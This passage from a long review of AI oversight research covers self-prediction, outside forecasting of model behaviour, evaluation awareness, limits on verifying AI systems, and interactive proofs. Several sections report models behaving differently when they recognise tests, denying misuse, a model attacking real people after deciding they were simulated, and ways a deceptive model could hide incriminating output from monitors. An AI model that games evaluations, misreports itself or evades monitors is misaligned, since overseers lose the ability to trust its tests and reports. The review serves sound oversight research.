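Some explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. Mayne and colleagues call these highly misleading and found them at rates of about 6 to 15 per cent, with the highest rates among the smallest models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

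### Where the studies conflict

Many of the apparent conflicts arise because the studies tested different tasks. Binder and colleagues' models successfully predicted simple properties of short responses. Blandfort and Pawar's had to predict rates across many situations, and Reber and colleagues' had to predict differences between long pieces of reasoning. A model could do well at the first task and badly at the others. Binder and colleagues' own failures on long responses support this explanation.

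The results on whether an edit or a hint changes an answer are harder to reconcile. Karvonen and colleagues found no own-model advantage, and neither did Binder and colleagues when they tested hints and challenges. But Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Belinda Li and others that did find one with hints, and Zeng and colleagues' results differ between pairs of models. Mayne and colleagues found an advantage in every model family, but it was only about half a percentage point to slightly over one point in raw accuracy, which a smaller experiment could easily miss. Other models trained on thousands of examples of a model's behaviour may also make up for a small disadvantage.

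The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks but is neither universal nor reliable. Further training could change this. In the experiments in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models' reports about their decisions became accurate long after the decisions did, and then improved sharply.

### Relying on a system's account of itself

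An overseer who can run the system in the relevant situation should do that instead of asking the system what it would do. Self-prediction would be most valuable where running the system is too dangerous or expensive, or where the situation is hard to recreate. Many of these situations involve long tasks and unfamiliar conditions, where self-prediction has worked worst. If the overseer has to ask, Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking what a capable AI agent would do, since the answers are about as accurate and less flattering.

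Explanations are more useful, because the overseer can often test them. If a model cites a principle or a feature of the case, the overseer can change the details and see whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. A single such test refuted GPT-5.2's stated principle. For a high-stakes decision, the overseer can also run the model several times and compare its reasoning, which shows disagreements that a single explanation would not reveal.

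A model's predictions of its own behaviour are less reliable if it has a reason to mislead. Mayne and colleagues' models had no clear incentive to do so, and the researchers leave open whether their results would hold for a model that did. A model with a high score can describe itself accurately but may not always do so. The overseer can measure the score only where someone can check the model's behaviour, so a deceptive model could be accurate there and lie about everything else. Better self-knowledge could even help such a model avoid detection. Naphade and colleagues point out that a model able to foresee its own incriminating output could avoid producing it where a monitor would notice.

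Denials are especially weak evidence. In one of Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations, models almost always denied that they would misuse tools under pressure. Questions about AI agents in general drew more varied answers, which tracked the models' real behaviour better. The researchers couldn't fully determine whether the models were misreporting what they would do or didn't know. Either way, a model that denies everything doesn't help the overseer tell safe situations from dangerous ones. An admission is stronger evidence because it goes against the models' usual bias, but the overseer still needs to check it.

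## How well outside observers predict a model's behaviour

An overseer who can't rely on a model's account of itself can try to forecast the model's behaviour from outside, using its past behaviour, its answers to related questions, or experiments on other models. These forecasts tend to be better for familiar situations than for new ones. A set of theorems gives the exact limits of forecasting from past behaviour.

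### What past behaviour can settle

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how far an AI system's behaviour in one setting determines what it will do in another. Their assumptions favour the observer. The system always picks the action it expects to work best, by a measure the observer knows. It is right about the effects of its actions in the original setting, where the observer has unlimited data. But the observer can't see the system's causal model, meaning its beliefs about what causes what.

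The paper's example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Forty per cent of patients have healthy blood pressure, and among them A cures half and B cures everyone. Among the other 60 per cent, each treatment cures a third. A hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which makes everyone's blood pressure healthy. The observer has to predict which treatment the AI will choose for these patients.

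The observer can't tell, for example, whether the AI believes that B would cure 80 per cent of these patients and A 20 per cent, or that B would cure 40 per cent and A 80 per cent. Both beliefs fit the records, because the records contain nobody whose blood pressure became healthy because of the drug.

The records narrow the possibilities. For the 40 per cent whose blood pressure was already healthy, the drug changes nothing. B cures all of them and A cures half, which gives B a lead of 20 percentage points across the whole population. The remaining 60 per cent could respond in any way, from A curing them all and B curing none to the reverse. So the AI must believe that B's overall lead is between 20 − 60 = −40 points and 20 + 60 = +80 points. Since this range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either choice.

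For a change like this one, which fixes some variable at a known value, the observer can rule out A only if

(B's lead among familiar cases) − (share of unfamiliar cases) > 0

where the lead is again a share of the whole population. If 80 per cent of patients had healthy blood pressure to begin with, B would lead by 40 points among them and could lose at most 20 among the rest, so the AI would certainly choose B. Bellot and colleagues prove that the condition is exact. Whenever it fails, some pair of causal models fits all the data and leads to different choices.

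Data from further experiments can narrow the range, while weaker assumptions widen it. If the AI knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, no record of its behaviour rules out any choice. The AI might also have learned to pursue a proxy for being cured. If the proxy is present in at least 90 per cent of cures, the guaranteed minimum for B's lead falls from −40 points to −64. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to being cured, the record again rules out no choice.

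These are worst-case results, so only experiments can show how often an observer will be right in practice.

### Predicting some answers from others

Single choices can be quite predictable if the observer has already asked the model about the same case. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, they asked three questions about how likely something was and 13 that required a yes-or-no decision.

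Smolin and Wilder then tried to summarise a model's view of each case in one number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. They inferred this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, these predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Less capable models were much harder to predict.

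The reason seems to be consistency. Some of the questions posed the same decision in different words, such as "act if the probability is above one third", "a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm", or a bet that wins two points or loses one. A perfectly consistent model would act at the same degree of belief each time. The strongest models came close, while weaker ones often needed to be more confident before placing the bet. For the most capable models, the method also accurately predicted responses to a wording and a domain it hadn't used before.

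This helps a weak overseer, who doesn't need to know whether the patient has kidney disease. For the best models, asking for the probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. But the overseer has to ask about the specific case, and the answer has to be honest. The decisions were also short and isolated, unlike the long tasks people now give AI agents.

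When two of the models reasoned about the same case several times, about half the variation in their stated probabilities came from chance differences in their reasoning. A model's answers in one run therefore predicted its decisions in that run better than its decisions in another run.

### Forecasting a newer model with an older one

An observer can also make a forecast before the model answers. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) used Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, to forecast two newer and somewhat larger models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. Qwen2.5 read a prompt, and a separate network used its activations to predict the newer model's average activations over every word of several sampled answers.

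The forecasting network was trained on 100,000 prompts from real conversations and tested on 3,000 others. Forecasts were scored by R², which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than always guessing the average. Forecasts based on an older model's activations scored 0.81 for Qwen3.5 and 0.82 for Gemma 4, compared with 0.86 and 0.85 for forecasts based on the target's own activations. So almost everything that was predictable from the target's activations was also predictable from the older model's.

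The forecasts fall far short of showing what the newer model will write, because averaging removes the wording and many different answers can have similar averages. They also gave little indication of which prompts would make Gemma 4's answers vary most. In a separate test, forecasts made from Qwen3.5's own activations helped predict behaviours such as deception, though some of the improvements over simpler methods were small.

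The method also depends on many examples of the newer model's answers to similar prompts. He and Jiralerspong trained a version on 500,000 ordinary prompts, using Qwen3.5's own activations. It scored 0.87 on new prompts from the same source, but 0.73 on prompts from a catalogue of unexpected AI behaviour and 0.68 on a test of following instructions.

### Forecasting the side effects of training

Developers regularly train models to change their behaviour, and would like to know what else will change. Hunter, Terry and colleagues studied this in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), using 24 traits, including cooperation, spitefulness and power-seeking. They trained three models to show one trait at a time, with 50 examples per trait, and measured how the other traits changed.

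They then asked Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable model than any of the three, to forecast these side effects. It had a description of the experiment and the definitions of the traits, but no results. They scored the forecasts by rank correlation, which measures only how well they order the changes. Claude's best forecasts scored about 0.35. When told to assume that traits go together in models as they do in people, it scored 0.32.

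Running the same training on the other two models gave a much better forecast, with a correlation of 0.71. Instructing a model to show the trait, without training it, and measuring what else changed gave a correlation of 0.58. Part of Claude's disadvantage came from making one set of forecasts for all three models, which didn't respond identically. But they responded similarly enough that a single set could have done far better than 0.35.

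Some of the side effects would have surprised most people. Training models to be cooperative made them more punitive and more willing to comply with harmful requests, whereas human psychology suggests they would become less willing to comply.

The forecaster in this experiment did poorly even though it was stronger than the systems it was forecasting. An overseer weaker than the system has even less reason to trust its intuition about a new kind of training. It would do better to try the training on other models first, if it can find ones that are similar enough. Hunter and colleagues had only three models, two of them versions of Qwen3.5, and tried each combination of trait, method and model once. The side effects were noticeably different when they trained with reinforcement learning instead of examples.

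### From ten thousand tests to a million uses

Suppose an overseer tests a model 10,000 times and sees no failures. How many failures might there be in a million uses?

If each use has the same chance p of failing, the chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 tests is (1 − p)^10,000. This is 5 per cent when p is about 0.0003, and a higher failure rate would cause at least one failure in the tests more than 95 per cent of the time. So the usual 95 per cent upper limit is about 3 in 10,000, or about 300 failures in a million uses. A model that fails once in 100,000 uses has a 90 per cent chance of passing all 10,000 tests, and will then fail about ten times in a million uses. Lowering the upper limit to one failure in a million uses would take about three million tests without a failure.

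Ordinary tests record only whether a model failed, not how close it came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each question's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the question produces a particular bad output. An overseer can estimate this by asking the same question many times or, for one specific output, calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

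Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability grows in a regular way as the number of questions increases. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a chance of 10⁻⁶ of producing the bad output, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 questions will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60. The overseer can therefore forecast a serious risk even if no test has produced a bad answer. Unlike the theoretical estimates of rare outputs discussed earlier, this method extends a trend in the test results without explaining them.

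In tests on requests for help with dangerous substances, researchers used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 per cent of the time. Going from 10,000 tests to a million uses is also a hundredfold increase, but the researchers didn't test forecasts at that scale. Across all the sample sizes they tried, forecasts for the single riskiest question were within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time. About a third of these forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

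Each forecast uses only the ten riskiest questions in the sample, so a different sample can produce a noticeably different forecast. If one kind of question is far more dangerous than the rest but too rare to appear in the sample, the trend will not reflect it.

Both calculations assume that the tests are a fair sample of real use. Jones and colleagues state this assumption, and consider only people who don't adapt their requests to the model's answers. They note that developers can get a fairer sample from an early trial with real users, but real use changes over time.

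### When the model recognises a test

Even when test requests exactly copy real ones, a model may be able to tell that it is being tested and behave differently. The overseer would then learn how the model behaves in tests, but possibly very little about how it behaves elsewhere.

Models now very often consider whether they are being evaluated. In one test before its release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96 per cent of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

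Suppose that a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects it is being tested, and that it suspects this in 96 per cent of 10,000 tests but never in ordinary use. Only the other 400 tests would then be informative about ordinary use. If the model failed none of them, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 7,500 in a million uses, instead of the 300 in a million calculated from all 10,000 tests. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this. A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it, and it may suspect tests in ordinary use too.

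Anthropic has looked for signs that its models act differently when they suspect they are being tested. Investigators with access to a model's internal activity reviewed records of its behaviour in audits, and an AI judge scored the records. In 43 per cent of the records for Mythos 5.2, the judge found that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 36 per cent for the earlier Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes these figures from the system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. cheema objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how the choices changed, so readers can't tell whether to expect better or worse behaviour in real use.

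One small experiment suggests that a model could behave worse in real use than in tests. peralice (2026) gave another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and reported the results in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. The model cheated 34 per cent of the time, but only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line announcing a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

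Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found a gap in the other direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its success rate. Telling it what the test measured did, and right and wrong descriptions moved the rate in opposite directions. The gaps were largest in the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly.

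These results may be compatible. The line that peralice added told Fable 5.2 both that it was being tested and that the test was about its behaviour. If the effect depends on the model's guess about the test's purpose, a correct guess could make the model look safer than it is, and a wrong one could make it look less safe. In that case, the overseer couldn't correct the results by adjusting them all in the same direction.

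A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that real people would be harmed. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning dismisses the situation as a simulation.

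Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret when the model recognises the test. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 recognise tests so often that Apollo doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

### Which forecasts hold up

Observers can most safely predict a model's average behaviour on familiar inputs, provided that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Individual decisions are harder to predict. Once a capable model has given a probability for a patient, an observer can predict its decision about that patient fairly well. An observer who hasn't asked for the probability has only the average to go on, and the model may reach a different answer if it reasons through the case again.

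Forecasts of a system's behaviour are least reliable in new situations. A theorem can sometimes guarantee what the system will choose, but only when the observer knows the system's goals and most of the new cases resemble old ones. Otherwise the best forecasts come from testing something similar, as Hunter and colleagues did when they repeated the training on other models.

Developers can make some new situations familiar by releasing a model to a few users first and measuring what happens. Data from real use is also less affected by models recognising that they are being tested, and OpenAI has begun to track the gap between its tests and real use directly. A limited release works for failures that are common enough to appear early and mild enough to tolerate while the developers learn from them. If a single failure would be a disaster, the overseer needs a way to catch it in the output before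 anyone acts on that output.

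## What undecidability and hardness results say about checking an AI system

An overseer who can't afford a single failure would like a proof that a system never causes one, whatever input it receives. Engineers sometimes get such proofs for ordinary software. Several authors argue that nobody will ever get one for advanced AI, because of a limit on computation that Alan Turing discovered in 1936. Their argument runs as follows:

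1. An advanced AI system is a general program, able to carry out any computation.
2. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, such as being harmless.
3. So no overseer can certify that an advanced AI system is safe.

Step 2 is a theorem. The disagreement is about whether step 1 has to be true of the systems people build, and whether step 3 follows.

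### From halting to harm

The halting problem is to decide, given any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Running the program may not settle this, because a program still running after a year might stop the next day. Turing proved that no program can answer correctly in every case. He used another diagonal argument, with a program that does the opposite of whatever a supposed halting checker predicts it will do.

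In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided that it depends only on what the program computes. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it ever outputs the word "attack". Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is under 100 lines long, which is easy to check.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the same reasoning to harm. If a procedure called Harm could always decide correctly whether a program will harm people, it could be used to solve the halting problem. For any program T and input I, one can write a program called HaltHarm that first runs T on I in isolation and then executes a command that harms people. HaltHarm reaches the harmful command only if T halts, so running Harm on HaltHarm would reveal whether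 T halts. Since nothing can solve the halting problem, Harm can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend undecidability from arbitrary programs to AI by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program on any input. They conclude that no algorithm can contain such a machine, which would require stopping it whenever it would harm people and letting it run otherwise. They accept that an approximate checker might have an arbitrarily small but nonzero error rate.

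### The strongest claims

Yampolskiy (2023), in *Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that no human or AI, however capable, can monitor advanced AI systems well enough to predict all their capabilities before they appear. He relies mostly on the complexity of these systems and the limits of human understanding and reaction times, so his argument is less of a proof than the one from halting. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in their survey *Impossibility Results in AI*, make the more modest and much more defensible claim that results like Rice's rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security.

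Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that, over an open-ended range of inputs, a checker can have any two of the three qualities an overseer would want, but not all three. The qualities are soundness (it never certifies a bad system), completeness (it certifies every good one) and speed (its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the system).

Part of Agarwal's proof relies on a fast checker being able to run only a limited number of tests, so an aligned system and a misaligned one might give the same outputs on all of them. For example, a system might output 1 for every number above some threshold, and count as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Tests at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on can't distinguish a threshold of 0.04 from one of 0.06. But an overseer who can read the system's code can look up the threshold, so this part of the proof shows a limit on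 testing, not on every kind of fast checking.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, reaches a related conclusion using program length. For any fixed, sound verifier, there is a level of complexity above which it fails to certify some systems that comply with the policy, though it can still certify others. For example, a program that prints a million random digits is very complex by this measure, but it is easy to verify that it never sends an email.

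Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the most sweeping claim, about systems that rewrite themselves, in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a system's next modification will keep it safe, even if an overseer has certified the system today. This is Rice's theorem again, applied to the property of staying safe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a safety certificate can last only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system is no longer general.

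That conclusion depends heavily on what "general" means. Gumbau Mezquita's definition includes unrestricted self-modification. Amin proposes letting a system change itself only when it supplies a proof that the change is safe. Such a system could keep changing without losing its certificate. Gumbau Mezquita holds that methods of this kind sacrifice some freedom of self-modification, some speed or some certainty, but many overseers would happily accept limits on self-modification.

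### Proofs about particular systems

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge replied to Alfonseca and colleagues in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The reply points out that Rice's theorem is about procedures that work for every program, whereas an overseer needs to know about one particular program. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem.

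Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard the problem is with an example that supports this reply. They note that nobody had been able to determine whether about 40 Turing machines with only five internal states run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the remaining cases, with a computer-checked proof that every five-state machine of the standard type, started on a blank tape, either stops within 47,176,870 steps or never stops. No general method for the halting problem exists, but people solved it for this whole class by using different methods on different machines.

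To prove something about a system, engineers have to build it so that a proof is possible. They have done this for an operating system by writing the code with the proof in mind. A neural network's weights are set by training, which doesn't arrange them to make proofs easy.

CSER also rejects step 1, since developers could build even a very capable AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs. That would seriously limit AI agents, because much of what they now do is write and run code. A milder restriction would let agents run only programs in which every loop has a fixed limit, so that every program halts. Most useful programs can be written this way. Alfonseca and colleagues object that restricted programs would be no use against problems like epidemics and climate change, but they don't show that any of these problems requires an unrestricted program.

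If CSER is right, its reply refutes a proof that certification is impossible, but an overseer may still be unable to foresee what a particular AI system will do. CSER acknowledges that the programs can be very complex and have unintended consequences.

### Systems built to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that nobody can check an arbitrary AI system and propose building systems only from parts and operations already proved to have the desired property. They start from the fact that an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of computation for each input and then stops. If its inputs are L bits long, an overseer can in principle run it on all 2ᴸ possible inputs and judge every output.

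Checking every possible input is impractical for all but the smallest inputs. A 300-bit input holds less than 40 characters of ordinary text but has 2³⁰⁰ possible values, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Checking every state of a whole computer is also impractical, because a machine with M bits of memory has 2ᴹ possible states. As Melo and colleagues point out, this would take a much bigger computer, which would itself need checking by an even bigger one.

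It is easier to filter an AI system's outputs than to check the system itself. A separate program evaluates each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a safe default. For example, a filter could block any payment above $100. The overseer can then be certain that no single payment will exceed $100, however clever the AI is, without examining the AI.

A filter that replaces rejected outputs with a default works for any system that halts, but it requires a program that correctly judges outputs. Checking a payment limit takes one line of code, but harmless advice has no such short specification. The filter also has to run on every output, and the default may be useless to whoever asked.

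The guarantee can disappear when developers turn a model into an agent. A language model might never produce the marker that ends its answer, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of steps. If they then run the model in a loop, with each output leading to the next, the loop may never end. A filter that approves each output separately could also miss harm that builds up over many outputs, such as a hundred payments of $99. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the whole agent to stop, which limits the length of the jobs it can do. They stress that an agent that always halts may still be misaligned, though halting makes it possible, in principle, to check.

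Gumbau Mezquita replies that the difficulty remains in another form despite this. Checking one fixed, finite system can still be PSPACE-hard, so every known method takes exponential time on some cases. A guarantee for one finite system also doesn't extend to all finite systems, because Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that the general question is undecidable. But an overseer needs a guarantee for all possible finite systems only if the AI is free to turn itself into any of them.

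### Checkers that reject too much

An overseer can also use a checker that refuses to certify anything it can't prove safe. Such a checker could handle HaltHarm by rejecting every program that contains the harmful command. If T never halts, HaltHarm is harmless and the checker is wrong to reject it, but nobody loses anything of value. The undecidability proof rules out only checkers that classify every harmful program and every harmless program correctly.

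Programmers rely on checkers like this every day. Many compilers reject any program that might add a number to a word, even if the faulty line would never run. Some of the rejected programs would have worked, but programmers accept this because they can usually rewrite those programs so that they pass.

Rejection is a much bigger problem if developers can't do the same. A checker that certified no trained network would be sound but useless to anyone who wanted to use one. How serious the problem is therefore depends on how many useful systems the checker can certify. A checker also can't look for real-world harm the way it looks for a command, because an email that leads to a disaster may be sent with the same commands as any other email.

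### What it takes to check a finite network

The models people use today are finite. Agarwal acknowledges that language models with fixed limits on input length and numerical precision are not general programs in the sense Rice's theorem requires. Checking them is decidable, so the question is how long it takes.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. Each unit in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the total if it is positive and 0 if it isn't. A few such units can imitate "and", "or" and "not", so a network can represent any logical formula. Checking whether some input makes the network output 1 is then equivalent to checking whether some combination of true and false values makes the formula true, and no known method does that quickly for every formula.

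It is easier to confirm that the network has a dangerous input than to confirm that it has none. Anyone who is given a dangerous input can confirm it by running the network once. To certify that the network is safe, however, an overseer has to show that no such input exists, and there may be no short proof of that.

A tiny network shows how verification tools work. Its input x lies between −1 and 1. One unit outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, another does the same for −x, and the network adds the two results. The overseer wants to prove that the total never exceeds 1.5. Each unit outputs at most 1, so the total is at most 2, but this limit is too high to prove the claim. The tool then splits the problem into two cases. If x is 0 or more, the second unit outputs 0 and the total is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and the total is also at most 1. This proves the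 claim for every x.

The quick calculation is sound but can be too pessimistic, and splitting the problem into cases makes it more precise. Each unit can be on or off, so a network with 300 units could require up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Good tools find bounds tight enough to settle many cases at once, so they avoid checking nearly all of them individually.

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. The 2025 competition ranked seven tools on 25 sets of problems, with at most six hours for each set (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines quickly computed limits with splitting, much like the example above.

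The problems included networks of very different sizes. Those for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, have five inputs and 300 units each. VGG16, an image classifier, has about 138 million weights. But the claims tools try to prove about image classifiers are usually narrow. For instance, a tool might prove that small changes to the pixels of one picture won't change its label, which gives no information about other pictures. Within such a small range of inputs, most units are either always on or always off, which leaves far fewer cases to check.

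Large language models are far beyond this. They are transformers, networks that can pass information between any two positions in a text, and many have hundreds of billions of weights. Some tools in the competition can handle transformers to some extent, but *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reports that researchers have done little work on verifying them. The tools also need the claim to be stated as numerical conditions on inputs and outputs, so an overseer can't simply use them to prove that a model's advice is harmless.

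### Transformers and very long inputs

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies the problem of deciding whether any text makes a simplified transformer answer "yes". In this transformer, each position takes information from exactly one other position. If "yes" stands for a forbidden output, an overseer would want to know whether such a text exists.

The problem is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory exponential in the size of the transformer. Unlike NP-completeness, this rules out a polynomial-time method whether or not P equals NP. Under standard assumptions, the running time is doubly exponential, like 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

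A small transformer can check whether a very long count is correct. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct transformers whose size grows only polynomially with n, but whose shortest accepted text has at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols. For n = 10, this is more than 10³⁰⁸ symbols. If accepting a text were the fault, an overseer who tried every shorter text would not find it.

No real model could process such a text, since every model has a maximum input length. With that limit, anyone can again confirm a dangerous input by running the model, so the problem is back in NP. The EXPSPACE result therefore matters less for today's models than it first appears. Bergsträßer and colleagues also found types of transformer that are easier to check, and suggest looking for others that can't encode such large counters.

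These are all worst-case results. Großmann (2026) uses several of them in *AI Alignment is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* to argue that nobody can guarantee alignment under open-ended conditions, but grants that they don't make every restricted system or property hard to check. Training isn't designed to produce hard cases, and developers can train a network partly to make it easier to verify. But standard cryptographic assumptions imply that some models can have flaws that no efficient inspection will find.

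### Why a stronger overseer faces the same limits

None of these proofs depends on the overseer being weaker than the system. Rice's theorem applies to every algorithm, so a superintelligent overseer that is itself a program can't decide the halting problem either. The five-state Turing machines are far simpler than the people who studied them, yet it took 35 years to prove that none of those that halt runs longer than one discovered in 1989. A weak overseer can be certain that a much stronger AI won't get a $200 payment through a filter with a $100 limit. How checkable a system is depends on its design and the property in question, which can matter more than the overseer's ability.

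In the worst case, each extra unit in a network doubles the number of cases to check, so an overseer with a million times more computing power can check a network with only about 20 more units. Greater skill may help more, because a skilled overseer might notice structure that makes a particular network easy to check.

Gumbau Mezquita uses this shared limit to argue against having one AI supervise another. A supervisor able to verify everything about a general AI would have to be a general AI itself, so it would need to be verified too, and so on without end. This is a good argument against expecting a chain of supervisors to give an absolute guarantee about a whole system. It is much weaker against a supervisor that only has to judge one answer at a time, especially if the system that gave the answer can be made to help check it.

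## How a weak verifier can check a stronger prover

A system can help an overseer check its answer by supplying a certificate, such as a chess mate in three with a reply to every defence. But many true claims, such as "this network has no dangerous input", have no known short certificate. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, proposed checking such claims by asking the prover randomly chosen questions.

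Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, she is right every time. If they are the same, she can only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 right answers, he has good reason to believe her, though he still can't see the difference.

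In an interactive proof, a strong, untrusted prover argues for a claim, and a weak verifier tests the argument. The protocol must be complete, meaning an honest prover can get the verifier to accept any true claim. It must also be sound, meaning no prover can get the verifier to accept a false claim except with small probability.

Soundness covers every strategy a prover might use, so the verifier doesn't have to predict the prover or know its goals. The verifier's coin tosses protect it because the prover can't predict them.

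### The sum-check protocol

Many interactive proofs rely on the sum-check protocol, which *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) credits to Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. The protocol reduces a claim about the sum of a huge number of values to a claim about one value.

For a small example, let g(x, y) = 2x + xy, and suppose the prover claims that the values of g add up to 5 when x and y each take the values 0 and 1. All arithmetic is modulo 97, so only the remainder after dividing by 97 matters. The four values are 0, 0, 2 and 3, so the claim is true. The verifier can confirm it without adding them up:

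1. The prover adds g(x, 0) and g(x, 1), leaving x unknown, and sends the result, 5x. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 5.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 96, say 10, and puts it in place of x. Since 5 × 10 = 50, the prover must now show that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 50.
3. The prover sends g(10, y), which is 20 + 10y. The verifier checks that its values at y = 0 and y = 1, which are 20 and 30, add up to 50.
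4. The verifier picks another random number, say 7, and gets 20 + 70 = 90. It then works out g(10, 7) directly from the formula for g. This is also 90, so it accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the total is 6. The true line, 5x, would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a false one, such as 6x. At x = 10 this gives 60 instead of 50, so the prover has to defend another false claim, that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 60. It might send 20 + 20y, which passes the next check. But at y = 7 this gives 160, or 63 modulo 97, while g(10, 7) is 90, so the verifier rejects the claim.

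The prover's lie goes undetected only if a random number falls where the false line meets the true one. Two different lines meet at most once, so the chance of this is at most 1/97 in each round and 2/97 overall, or about 2 per cent. A prover who lies about a single total has to lie about nearly every point the verifier might pick. The verifier must also accept only straight lines, because a more complicated curve could cross the true line many times. The proof that the protocol is sound depends on this rule, and *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) aims to check that proof by computer.

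The verifier saves far more work on larger sums. With 300 variables there are 2³⁰⁰ values to add, but the verifier needs only 300 rounds and, as *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) points out, computes g only once, in the final check. If g is again a straight line in each variable, the chance of error is at most 300 divided by the modulus. A modulus of 97 would be useless here because 300/97 is greater than 1, but with a prime near 2⁶¹ the chance is less than one in a million billion.

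Sums like this can settle questions of logic. If we replace "x and y" with xy and "not x" with 1 − x, any logical formula becomes a polynomial that equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Adding up the polynomial's values over every combination of inputs counts the combinations that make the formula true. A prover can therefore show that the formula is never true by proving that the sum is zero, using a modulus too large for a nonzero count to wrap round to zero. A formula can also describe a finite neural network, so a strong enough prover could convince a weak verifier that the network has no dangerous input.

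### From unlimited provers to real ones

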